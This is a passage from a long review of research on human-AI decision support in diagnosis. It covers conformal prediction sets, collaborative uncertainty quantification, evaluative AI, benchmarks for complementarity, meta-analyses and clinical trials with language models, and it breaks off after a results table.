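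A strict list can also exclude the correct answer when a person would have chosen it alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and shows how to estimate it before anyone uses the system. Suppose a radiologist working alone gets 76 of 100 scans right, and the lists would omit the true diagnosis on 4 of those 76. If the assumption about shorter lists holds for every individual, the harm rate is exactly 4%.

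If the assumption holds only on average, which researchers can test, they can estimate only a range for the harm rate. For example, if the lists include the correct answer on 20 of the 24 scans that she got wrong, the harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, which may be too wide for a hospital to act on. Straitouri and colleagues' method lets designers set a limit on harm. In data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between limiting harm and raising accuracy.

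Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial in which people could ignore a model's list of suggested labels. The 450 participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. A third of them had no help, a third always saw the model's top three labels, and a third saw conformal lists. The two kinds of list contained the correct label about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels. Participants who saw conformal lists were more accurate than the other two groups in all three tasks, though they were not consistently faster.

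The trial had no group that was given a single recommendation, so it cannot show that a list is better. The advantage of conformal lists was greatest when they contained only one label, which amounts to a recommendation. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the lists slightly, from an average of 2.5 labels to 2.8. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had only one label. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing people when the model is confident enough to give one answer.

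The model alone was more accurate than the assisted participants on the emotion task, where it was right 67.2% of the time, and at classifying names. On the photographs, the model was right 83.3% of the time, but people did better even without help, and conformal lists improved their accuracy further. The lists therefore achieved complementarity in one task out of three.

The participants in these experiments were not specialists. Straitouri and colleagues mention a Google tool that gives clinicians a set of possible skin conditions based on photographs and the patient's history. They cite a study in which physicians and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

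A list also hides which of its entries are more credible, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out about conformal sets in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. With a cut-off of 12%, probabilities of 50% for metastasis and 40% for abscess produce the same list as 85% and 13%. A doctor deciding whether to drain an abscess would want to know which probabilities the classifier gave. Decision theory explains how a rational person should use a calibrated probability, but it is much harder to say how they should use an unranked list.

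### Starting from the person's own candidates

In all of these designs, the list comes from the AI system alone. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the person go first. The radiologist lists the diagnoses she considers plausible, and the AI system removes some and adds others. The resulting list is the joint output. It has to meet two requirements:

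P(truth missing from the final list | truth on her list) ≤ ε

P(truth on the final list | truth missing from her list) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits how often the AI system may drop a correct answer that the person already had, which Noorani and colleagues also call counterfactual harm. The second sets how often the system must recover a correct answer that the person missed. They call this complementarity, although it differs from the requirement that the person and the AI together be more accurate than either alone. The hospital chooses ε and δ.

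Many methods could satisfy both requirements, for example by listing every diagnosis. Noorani and colleagues look for the method with the shortest lists on average, and they prove that it applies two cut-offs to the probabilities. A diagnosis on the radiologist's list stays if its probability clears one cut-off, and any other diagnosis is added if its probability clears the other. Every entry makes the list longer by one, so including the most probable diagnoses first reaches a required rate with the fewest entries. The two requirements apply to separate groups of diagnoses, so each group needs its own cut-off.

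Suppose the radiologist proposes "metastasis, cyst" for the lesion described above. The AI system keeps each of her diagnoses to which it assigns a probability of at least 5%, and adds any other diagnosis to which it assigns at least 30%.

| Diagnosis | Probability | On her list? | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis | 50% | yes | 5% | kept |
| Abscess | 40% | no | 30% | added |
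| Hemangioma | 8% | no | 30% | left out |
| Cyst | 2% | yes | 5% | removed |

The final list is "metastasis, abscess". If the lesion is an abscess, the AI system has added a diagnosis she missed, but if it is a cyst, the system has removed the right answer. The list excludes hemangioma, at 8%, but would have included it if she had proposed it. The cut-offs therefore give weight to her judgement without requiring her to state a probability.

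The hospital can set the cut-offs from past cases. Suppose radiologists listed possible diagnoses in 100 cases, and 80 of the lists included the true one. To lose at most 5% of the true diagnoses that radiologists listed, the hospital picks a cut-off that the true diagnosis clears in 77 of those 80 cases. To recover 70% of the ones they missed, it picks a second cut-off that the true diagnosis clears in 15 of the other 20. (The exact percentages would give 76 and 14 cases, and the extra case corrects for the small sample.) The second cut-off is harder to set for a skilled radiologist, because she misses few diagnoses. To promise 90% recovery, the hospital needs at least nine missed cases, and with fewer, the method adds every possible diagnosis to the list.

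The proof that these lists are as short as possible assumes that the radiologist's list depends only on the case data used to compute the probabilities. It therefore does not cover a doctor who has examined the patient and noticed something not in that data. The two rates still hold for her, but a rule that learned what her proposals reveal about the patient might produce shorter lists.

Noorani and colleagues tested the scheme on stored and simulated data. One test used the distorted photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The "human" list for each photograph held the labels that several people had chosen most often, so it represents a small crowd. On the most distorted photographs, two-label human lists contained the correct label 80.1% of the time. The final lists contained it 90.2% of the time and were shorter, averaging 1.49 labels. Lists from the AI alone averaged 1.65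 labels at the same rate. On less distorted photographs, one-label human lists led to final lists that contained the correct label 97.6% of the time and averaged 1.43 labels, compared with 2.27 for the AI alone at that rate.

The rise from 80.1% to 90.2% follows from the settings. If the system keeps 95% of the correct answers people had listed and recovers 70% of those they missed, the expected rate is 0.95 × 80.1% + 0.70 × 19.9%, or 90.0%. (The results table gives 0.70 as δ, the permitted miss rate, but the reported figures fit only if it is the recovery rate.) The lists also became shorter than either party's at that rate, which is the meaningful result.

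Another test used synthetic patient records, with a rule-based diagnostic system in place of a doctor. The system's top diagnosis was right 71% of the time. Combined with GPT-5, it produced lists that contained the correct diagnosis 91% of the time and averaged 1.59 diagnoses, while GPT-5 alone needed 1.76. With the weaker GPT-4o, the combined lists reached 90% with 2.84 diagnoses, while GPT-4o alone needed 4.64 to reach 88%. Adding the rule-based system shortened the lists much more when the model was weaker, so a human list may add less to newer models.

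These figures are not accuracy rates, because someone still has to choose one diagnosis from the final list, and these tests did not include that step.

### Several rounds and user-defined rules

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extend the scheme to conversations in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. In each round, the person gives a list and a written message, and the AI system replies with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop, whether or not the two agree. After each case, the system receives the true answer.

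With several rounds, it is less clear when the person counts as having had the truth. Suppose the radiologist lists "abscess" in round one and drops it in round two. A rule could protect only the diagnoses on her current list, only those on both of her last two lists, or every diagnosis she has listed so far. Only the last option would require the AI system to keep "abscess" on its round-two list. The user chooses this rule and a second one that sets when the AI system must supply a truth the person missed. In the experiments, the system had to do so only in the final round. Harm occurs in a case if the AI's list omits the truth in any round where the first rule protects it.

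Past cases are no longer a safe basis for the cut-offs, because the AI's lists influence what the person proposes next. The system therefore adjusts its thresholds after every case. For protected diagnoses, the update is

new τ = max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}

where E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not, ε is the target rate, and η is the step size. The AI system lists a protected diagnosis when its probability is at least 1 − τ. Suppose the target is 5%, the step size is 0.02 and τ is 0.90, so protected diagnoses stay on the list at 10% or more. A harmful case raises τ by 0.019, and the cut-off falls to 8.1%. Each harmless case lowers τ by 0.001. It takes 19 harmless cases to cancel one harmful case, so the rate settles near one in twenty. A second threshold, for truths that the person missed, works the same way.

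Noorani and colleagues prove that after T cases

harm rate ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

whatever the person does and however good the AI is. The proof relies on the fact that τ cannot rise above 1 + η. Once τ reaches 1, the AI system lists every protected diagnosis, so no harm can occur and τ stops rising. This limits the number of harmful cases beyond the target. With a step size of 0.02, there can be at most 51 of them, which puts the bound at 10.1% after 1,000 cases and 5.5% after 10,000.

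These rates are shares of all cases, unlike those in the single-round scheme. If a doctor misses the correct diagnosis in 20% of cases, a 20% target for failed recoveries allows the AI system to miss it every time she does. Users therefore need to know roughly how often they are wrong before they choose a target. The guarantee also covers only the lists, so the AI system could keep "abscess" on its list while arguing in its message that the lesion is something else.

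Noorani and colleagues first tested the method with two language models. GPT-4o-mini played a physician who knew the patient's age, sex and initial symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played the AI system, which had other clinical findings. The simulated physician kept a list of two diagnoses through up to six rounds. Error rates settled near their targets. When the system was allowed to cause more harm, the physician abandoned correct diagnoses more often. When the system had to recover more of the correct diagnoses the physician had missed, the physician found more of them. However, the physician was told that the AI's suggestions drew on evidence it could not see, and that it should not "stubbornly repeat" its previous answer. Its diagnoses therefore followed the AI's lists partly because of these instructions.

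In the second experiment, 50 people each judged 20 pictures, for 1,000 interactions in total. A participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated the number of triangles, squares or stars as a range of three consecutive numbers. The AI system, a Gemini model working from a degraded copy of the picture, replied with a list of numbers. The participant then saw the picture again for half a second and revised the range. The AI replied with a second list, and the participant gave a final range.

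Each participant worked with one of three versions of the system.

| Version | Target for harm | Target for failed recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

The error rates again settled near the targets, although each new participant had different habits and abilities. With version A, people whose initial range included the right number lost it in 5.1% of trials without a harmful omission and 35.3% of trials with one. With version B, people whose initial range did not include the right number ended up with it in 35.8% of trials in which the AI supplied it and 6.4% of trials in which it did not.

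These comparisons probably overstate the influence of the lists. The AI is more likely to omit the right number when a picture is difficult, and people may be less sure of their answers to such pictures. Random assignment to versions avoids this problem. Participants with version B abandoned right answers more often than those with version A, and participants with version A recovered from wrong answers more often than those with version C. But there were only about 17 people per version, and no group received a single number as advice. The experiment supports the claim that the contents of a list affect people's answers, but not that lists lead to better answers than a single recommended number does.

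### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

A list of possible answers still gives the radiologist no reason to prefer one over another. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design he called evaluative AI. The person names a hypothesis, and the AI gives the evidence for and against it without recommending an answer. The person can then repeat this with other hypotheses. In 2025, Federico Cabitza and colleagues also studied protocols that separate the AI's support from the person's judgement.

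One way to measure the evidence is a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight = log₂ [ P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | hypothesis is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the radiologist suspects an abscess. Fever occurs in 60% of patients with an abscess and 15% of patients with other lesions, so its weight is log₂ 4, or +2. A thin lesion wall occurs in 10% of abscesses and 40% of other lesions, so its weight is −2. If the two findings are independent within each group, the weights sum to zero and the probability of an abscess does not change.

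An AI system that reported only this probability would give her nothing to correct. When she sees the separate weights, she may realise that the fever came from the flu the patient had last week. She can then ignore the +2, which leaves −2 from the thin wall. If the odds of an abscess were even to begin with, they are now one to four, a probability of 20%. She has used knowledge the AI system lacked, without having to work out how much its overall answer depended on the fever.

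Miller's group built a system of this kind and, in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), compared it with one that gave recommendations and one that gave explanations alone. People made more accurate decisions with the hypothesis-driven system and relied on the AI less. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with recommendations, as one would expect from a system that does not identify a best answer.

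Evaluative AI also depends on the person to think of the right hypothesis. If the radiologist considers only metastasis and cyst, accurate evidence about both may not lead her to consider an abscess. The prediction sets of Noorani and colleagues address this failure, since their second requirement is to add correct answers the person missed. A system could use such a list to suggest hypotheses and then show the evidence for each.

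### Comparing opinions on each part of a case

In evaluative AI, the person examines the AI's evidence but does not have to reveal their own. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the person does both. The system divides a case into dimensions, such as an applicant's grades and test scores. The person and the AI each give an opinion on every dimension, then they discuss the ones they disagree on. A language model conducts the conversation and draws on a separate predictive model for the AI's opinions. Either can revise its opinion on a dimension, and with it the overall prediction, before the person makes the final decision.

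Comparing the parts of two predictions can reveal disagreements that are not visible in the overall predictions. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each score three aspects of a lesion, with positive scores suggesting malignancy.

| Aspect | Radiologist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of the lesion | −1 | +3 |
| Size | +1 | +1 |
| Patient's history | +3 | −1 |
| Total | +3 | +3 |

If the radiologist and the AI system exchanged only totals, they would agree immediately and stop, even though they disagree about the edges and the history. If the AI system is right about the edges and the radiologist is right about the history, the correct total is +7, which neither of them proposed. The same problem arises in the agreement protocol where two people each hold one bit, except that here the radiologist and the AI system can see what to discuss by comparing the parts of their totals.

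Ma and colleagues tested the system on graduate admissions. Participants made better decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than with a conventional system that gave a recommendation and explained it. But the deliberative system also made people state an opinion on each dimension, showed them where they disagreed with the AI, let them discuss the disagreement, and let the AI revise its advice. Any of these differences could account for the improvement. For example, writing down a judgement on every dimension might help even if the AI never replied.

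The method suits cases that divide into parts which people can judge separately. It is harder to apply when a radiologist recognises an image as a whole, or when the meaning of one finding depends on another. It also requires the AI to revise its opinion for good reasons. If the language model gives in whenever the radiologist insists, the AI's scores will come to match hers, and she may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation of her view.

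## Does the restriction lower performance, or do people choose badly?

A radiologist who has to submit either her own answer or the AI's can go wrong in two ways. Both answers may be wrong, or one may be right and she picks the other. In the running example of 100 scans with two labels, she made 18 errors. Both answers were wrong on 5 of those scans, and on the other 13 she picked the wrong answer when the right one was available. Bad choices therefore caused most of her errors, and lifting the restriction could have helped with at most 5 scans.

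How much performance is lost to the restriction and how much to people's poor choices varies by task. A 2026 theorem appears to show that the restriction rules out success in every task, however well people choose, but that conclusion depends on the benchmark for success.

### The theorem on selectors

In June 2026 Ferrario proved that a selector can never achieve complementarity, whatever the task, the loss function or the quality of the predictions. The two-line proof uses the loss on a single case, ℓ.

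1. In every case, ℓ(joint output) ≥ min{ℓ(person), ℓ(AI)}, because the joint output is one of the two predictions.
2. Averaged over all cases, the loss of the joint output is therefore at least the average of min{ℓ(person), ℓ(AI)}.

That last average is the case-by-case benchmark, and Ferrario counts a pair as complementary only if its loss is strictly lower. Someone who always picks the better prediction only matches the benchmark. The argument also covers longer chains, such as an assistant, an expert and two AI systems, as long as each step passes on one of the answers it receives.

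The theorem is false under the aggregate benchmark, since the radiologist in the running example scored 82 by choosing, while the AI scored 80. Two cases with losses in arbitrary units are enough to show the difference.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person's loss** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **AI's loss** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Loss with perfect choice** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aggregate benchmark averages each party's losses and takes the smaller average. The case-by-case benchmark takes the smaller loss in each case and then averages. It is never larger than the aggregate benchmark, and the two are equal only if one party is at least as good as the other on every case. Suppose one party has losses of 0 and 4 on two cases, and the other has losses of 4 and 0. Each party alone has an average loss of 2, but the smaller loss is 0 in both cases. Choosing the better party each time therefore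 gains 2 under the aggregate benchmark and 0 under the case-by-case benchmark.

Because losses cannot be negative, no other protocol could have gained more than 0 on these two cases either. A conversation, a weighted average and an infallible expert would all fail the stricter test, so failing it is not, by itself, a reason to prefer another protocol to choosing.

### Arguments for each benchmark

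Ferrario defends the stricter benchmark with a variant of the same example. Suppose a protocol has a loss of 1 in both cases. Its average loss of 1 is lower than each party's average of 2, so the pair achieves complementarity under the aggregate benchmark. But in each case one party already had a perfect answer, and the protocol replaced it with a worse one. Ferrario argues that this matters in medicine, in the courts and in the monitoring of safety-critical systems, because a good average doesn't help a patient whose correct diagnosis was available but not used. The stricter benchmark also distinguishes choosing well among existing answers from producing an answer better than any of them.

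The case for the aggregate benchmark is that it compares the pair with options a hospital has, which are to let the radiologist read every scan or let the AI system do so. Ferrario accepts that this benchmark may be sufficient when the real alternative is a single fixed party and average performance is the main concern. Using the better of the two predictions in every case is not an available option, because nobody can tell which is better without knowing the true answer. A pair that performs worse than that standard may still be better than every available alternative.

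The stricter, case-by-case benchmark also counts bad luck as bad judgement. Suppose that, on one kind of scan, the AI is right 60% of the time and the radiologist is right on the other 40%, with nothing visible to distinguish the two groups. The best policy is to follow the AI on all of them, but the benchmark would still count an error on four scans in ten. Guo and colleagues raise a related objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which treats following the wrong party when both were almost equally likely to be right the same as following it when the other was clearly more likely to be right. Their own benchmark, the rational decision-maker's score, lies between the other two. In the running example, it would be 86 for someone who could only tell sharp scans from blurred ones, compared with 80 for the better party alone and 95 for a perfect selector.

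The case-by-case benchmark can also become harder to beat when more parties join, even if they add no information about the patients. Suppose one new adviser calls every scan benign and another calls every scan malignant. In each case, one of them is right, so the benchmark drops to zero errors and no team can beat it. The aggregate benchmark changes only if one of these two advisers has the lowest error rate. The case-by-case benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether a team is worth having, but it is still useful as a ceiling on what better choosing could achieve.

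### Averaged and amplified probabilities

Averaging also fails the stricter test when the question has two possible answers. Ferrario proves this for every rule whose result lies between the two stated probabilities, which includes all weighted averages. The proof requires only that giving more probability to the true label never increases the loss, which holds for the usual loss functions.

Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of malignancy at 70% and the AI system puts it at 50%. If the lesion is malignant, 70% is the better prediction, and if it is benign, 50% is. In either case, no value between 50% and 70% improves on the better prediction, because the truth on a yes-or-no question is either 0% or 100% and never lies between two probabilities.

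Averaging can still be useful despite the no-free-lunch theorem. On the 100 constructed scans from the discussion of that theorem, the averaged probabilities had a total squared error of 19.2, compared with 20 for each party alone, so averaging passes the aggregate test. It fails the stricter test because using the better prediction on each scan would have given a total of 15.2.

To beat the better of two probabilities in a given case, a rule has to go beyond both of them in the right direction. Ferrario's example is amplified log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The rule is

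log-odds of joint output = λ × [w × person's log-odds + (1 − w) × AI's log-odds]

where w is the weight on the person and λ is the amplification. With λ = 1 the result stays between the two predictions. A larger λ pushes it away from 50%. With equal weights and λ = 2 the two log-odds simply add up, which is the odds calculation for two independent opinions when the starting odds are even. Two opinions of 70% then give 84%.

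The rule also magnifies mistakes. The table shows the log loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label) when both parties say 70%.

| | No amplification: 70% | λ = 2: 84% | λ = 4: 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lesion is malignant** | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| **Lesion is benign** | 1.20 | 1.86 | 3.42 |

Going from 70% to 84% lowers the loss by 0.19 on each malignant lesion and raises it by 0.66 on each benign one, so it helps only if more than 78% of such lesions are malignant. If the two opinions rest on independent evidence, 84% are malignant and the amplification helps, but if both parties saw the same shadow, the share is still 70% and it does harm. With λ = 4 the break-even point rises to 87%, so the amplification does harm even when the evidence is independent.

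Ferrario found the same danger in simulated pairs of predictors. Pairs tended to beat the stricter benchmark when amplification moved many predictions beyond both originals in the right direction. But log loss has no upper limit, so a few predictions amplified in the wrong direction could cancel many gains.

### What experiments find on average

The theorems don't show how well real people do. The standard reference on that is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. To be included, an experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard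 deviation.

The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two parties (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). This is the aggregate benchmark, since the better party is the one with the better average. Always following that party would have met the benchmark, and because that rule is itself a selector, the theorem on selectors cannot explain the losses. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and on average the result was worse than the rule would have given. However, these people often had no way of knowing which party was better, whereas the researchers could work it out afterwards.

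When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks.

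| | People alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying images of birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by only 9 on the birds, yet the reviews count as a failure and the birds as a success. This is partly because a pair counts as complementary only if it beats both the person and the AI working alone. People started 18 points below the AI on the reviews and had to gain more than that to beat it, while on the birds they started above the AI, so any gain was enough.

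The meta-analysis compares restricted with unrestricted output only indirectly, by separating decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content. Decision tasks showed a loss (g = −0.27) and creation tasks a gain (g = 0.19), although the gain was based on 34 effect sizes and was not distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that the restriction causes the losses, because writing a text differs from classifying a scan in many ways besides the number of permitted answers.

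Experiments on generative AI show the same overall pattern as the earlier meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and screen these experiments and extract their data, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and on those the combination again did worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results on both comparisons were better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task, although division of labour had made no significant difference in the earlier meta-analysis. The new finding on division of labour is exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three stages of the agents' work.

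People may choose badly partly because of how experiments are set up. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of 30 trials without practice, and participants never learned which answers had been correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. When people received explanations of the AI's answers but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate came from 24 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

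None of these studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could account for the pattern. Berger and colleagues also examined trial-level data from three studies. Participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when the task gave them informative signals. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that in some experiments even an ideally rational participant could not have identified the correct response. Low scores in those experiments are weak evidence of how well people choose.

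### Seven clinical studies

The meta-analyses use average scores, which do not show whether a pair failed because both parties were wrong or because someone picked the wrong answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how often each of the eight reliance patterns occurred. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives these counts for seven studies with clinicians. In all seven, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Five of the studies used a simulated AI.

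Campagner and colleagues first work out when such a pair is complementary under the aggregate benchmark. They define three conditions.

- **Agreement:** if the person's first answer and the AI's are the same, the final answer does not change.
- **Human Correction:** when the final answer follows the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when the final answer follows the AI against the person's first answer, the AI is right more than half the time.

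If Agreement holds, the pair achieves complementarity exactly when both kinds of correction hold. Human Correction means that the person's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones, which makes the pair more accurate than the AI. In Schoeffer and colleagues' analysis, the same condition determines whether a pair beats its AI. Algorithmic Correction makes the pair more accurate than the person. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction alone is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

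Clinicians sometimes change an answer that the AI shares, so a general version has to include those cases. Call an agreed answer "spoiled" if it was right and the person changed it to a wrong one, and "repaired" if it was wrong and the person changed it to the right one. The pair is complementary exactly when both of these hold:

right overrides of the AI − wrong overrides > spoiled answers − repaired answers

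right switches to the AI − wrong switches > spoiled answers − repaired answers

These inequalities hold whenever complementarity does, so they cannot predict it, but they show where a human-AI pair gains and loses correct answers.

Three of the seven studies achieved complementarity: one on spinal fractures in X-rays, one on ulcerative colitis and one on colorectal lesions. The other four did not, and in each, Human Correction failed while Algorithmic Correction held. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap. In their view, a strong AI can make people so dependent on it that they stop catching its mistakes.

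The counts from the four unsuccessful studies better fit the explanation that Human Correction failed because too many overrides were mistaken, not because people had stopped overriding. In the knee MRI study, radiologists whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases (91%), while those whose first answer was wrong accepted right advice in 46 of 284 cases (16%). The other three studies show the same imbalance. People resisted wrong advice about 85% of the time and accepted right advice 34% to 41% of the time. Across the four studies, clinicians rejected right advice and stayed wrong 1,339 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 169 times.

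As a remedy, Campagner and colleagues recommend protocols that slow people down, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. All seven studies already did this. In the four where the person and the AI together did worse than the AI alone, slowing people down more could well have lowered performance further.

### What perfect choice would have scored

The same counts can be used to work out how accurate a perfect selector would have been. A perfect selector is right whenever at least one of the two first predictions is right. In the knee study, both were wrong in 83 of 1,548 decisions, so a perfect selector would have been right in the other 1,465, or 95%. The last two columns of the table come from similar arithmetic on the published counts, and Campagner and colleagues do not report them.

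| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Final answer | Perfect choice | Right choices when only one party was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 49% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 52% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 56% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 58% |
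| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 69% |

(The counts do not always match the description of the studies. For example, 21 professionals reading 20 ECGs would make 420 decisions, but the table of counts has 840.)

In every study, someone who always picked the better of the human's and the AI's answers would have done much better than either alone, so the restriction did not prevent complementarity. When only one of the two answers was right, the clinicians in the knee study chose it slightly less than half the time. Always following the AI would have been right in 56% of those cases.

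However, nobody could have reached the perfect-choice figures. If a person and an AI both guessed at random between two labels, each would be right half the time, but a selector that always picked the correct answer when either had it would be right 75% of the time. Some of the gap between 77% and 95% in the knee study must be this kind of luck. The counts alone do not show how much, because scoring Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker would require knowing what the radiologists could have seen in each case.

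The three successful pairs did not need answers that neither party had first given to succeed. They would still have beaten both parties if the clinicians had always ended with one of the two first predictions and had otherwise chosen as they did. Accuracy in the X-ray study would have been 90% instead of 88%, because when the orthopaedists and the AI first agreed, the orthopaedists changed 16 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 10 wrong ones. Accuracy would have been 83.4% in the colitis study and 79.6% in the colorectal study, each less than one point below the actual result.

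Final answers were more accurate than first answers in all seven studies. The ECG readers improved by 7 points but remained less accurate than the AI, while the clinicians in the colitis study improved by less than 2 points and achieved complementarity. People had started out ahead of the AI in all three studies that achieved complementarity and behind it in the other four. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern, and part of the reason in both cases is that people who start behind the AI must improve more to beat it. This is not the full explanation, since the X-ray readers also chose far better than anyone else.

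Choosing better between the two first predictions would not have removed every error, because sometimes both were wrong. This was true for 168 of the 282 wrong final answers in the ECG study, and for slightly more than half of the remaining errors in the studies on inflammatory lesions and colorectal lesions. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians were free to give another answer but corrected only 9 of 1,082 shared errors. They had received one piece of advice and had no chance to question it, so these numbers do not show what a longer exchange might have achieved.

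### Labels, probabilities and quantities

With two labels, most of the avoidable loss comes from people choosing badly between their own answer and the AI's. When the two answers differ, one of them is right, so the restriction can lower performance only when both give the same wrong label. To correct that error, a protocol has to overturn an answer that both parties support, as the odds calculation does when two weak warnings of a rare disease add up to a strong one.

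With more labels, the person and the AI can choose different wrong labels, and the right one may be a label that both rated as likely but neither ranked first. The table below gives probabilities for a liver lesion.

| | Cyst | Abscess | Metastasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist** | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| **AI system** | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| **Average** | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |

A selector returns "cyst" or "metastasis", while the average favours "abscess". If the lesion is an abscess, the averaged label is right where both parties were wrong, so it beats even the case-by-case benchmark. Under log loss the average gains nothing, because averaging leaves the probability of an abscess at 45%. More generally, Ferrario proves that under log loss, no rule that keeps each label's probability between the two stated ones can beat the better of the two predictions in any given case. The restriction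 can therefore reduce accuracy for someone who acts on the top label. We cannot tell by how much from the clinical counts, because they record only whether answers were right or wrong.

If the joint output is a probability, choosing one opinion discards information even when it is the best possible choice, as in the example of two independent opinions of 70%. Lifting the restriction helps only if whoever combines the opinions knows how much information they share, and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues misjudged this.

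The restriction lowers performance most for quantities such as a price or the size of a tumour, because the true value can lie between the two estimates. In the earlier weighted-average example, always choosing the better estimate still gave a summed squared error of 116, compared with about 9 for the best average. Under squared error, the best weight is the same for both benchmarks, because the benchmark changes only the score a pair has to beat. But when the person and the AI both overestimate, every average of their estimates is at least as far from the truth as the lower estimate, so choosing well between the two is better.

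## Does a longer exchange improve the decision?

A conversation might have helped the clinicians in the seven studies above by bringing out facts that only one party had, or by leading to an answer that neither had given at first. Several experiments have now let people exchange messages freely with a language model, but few of these experiments could detect either benefit.

To settle whether a longer exchange improves decisions, an experiment would need to allow a final answer that differs from both the person's and the AI's first answers. Otherwise, the exchange can only help the person choose between them. The person would also need to know something about the case that the AI does not, since drawing out such knowledge is the main reason to talk. The researchers would need to report how well the AI does alone, to show whether the pair does better.

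### Doctors and a language model with the same case

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a randomized trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, that gave physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could consult a language model as well as the usual reference sources, and the other had only those sources. Access to the model did not significantly improve scores. The median score was 74% for physicians without the model and 92% for the model alone, which also did significantly better than physicians who used it.

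One proposed explanation was that the doctors lacked practice in prompting. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore gave GPT-4 long instructions that structured its conversation with the doctor. The doctor and the AI each analyse the case. The AI then shows a table of candidate diagnoses, marks whether each came from the doctor, the AI or both, comments on the evidence, and invites discussion.

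Seventy doctors were randomly assigned to one of two workflows. In the AI-second workflow, they answered using the usual sources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised their answers. In the AI-first workflow, they could see the AI's analysis from the start. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

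| | Doctors | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers in the AI-second group | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Final answers in the AI-second group | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| Final answers in the AI-first group | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

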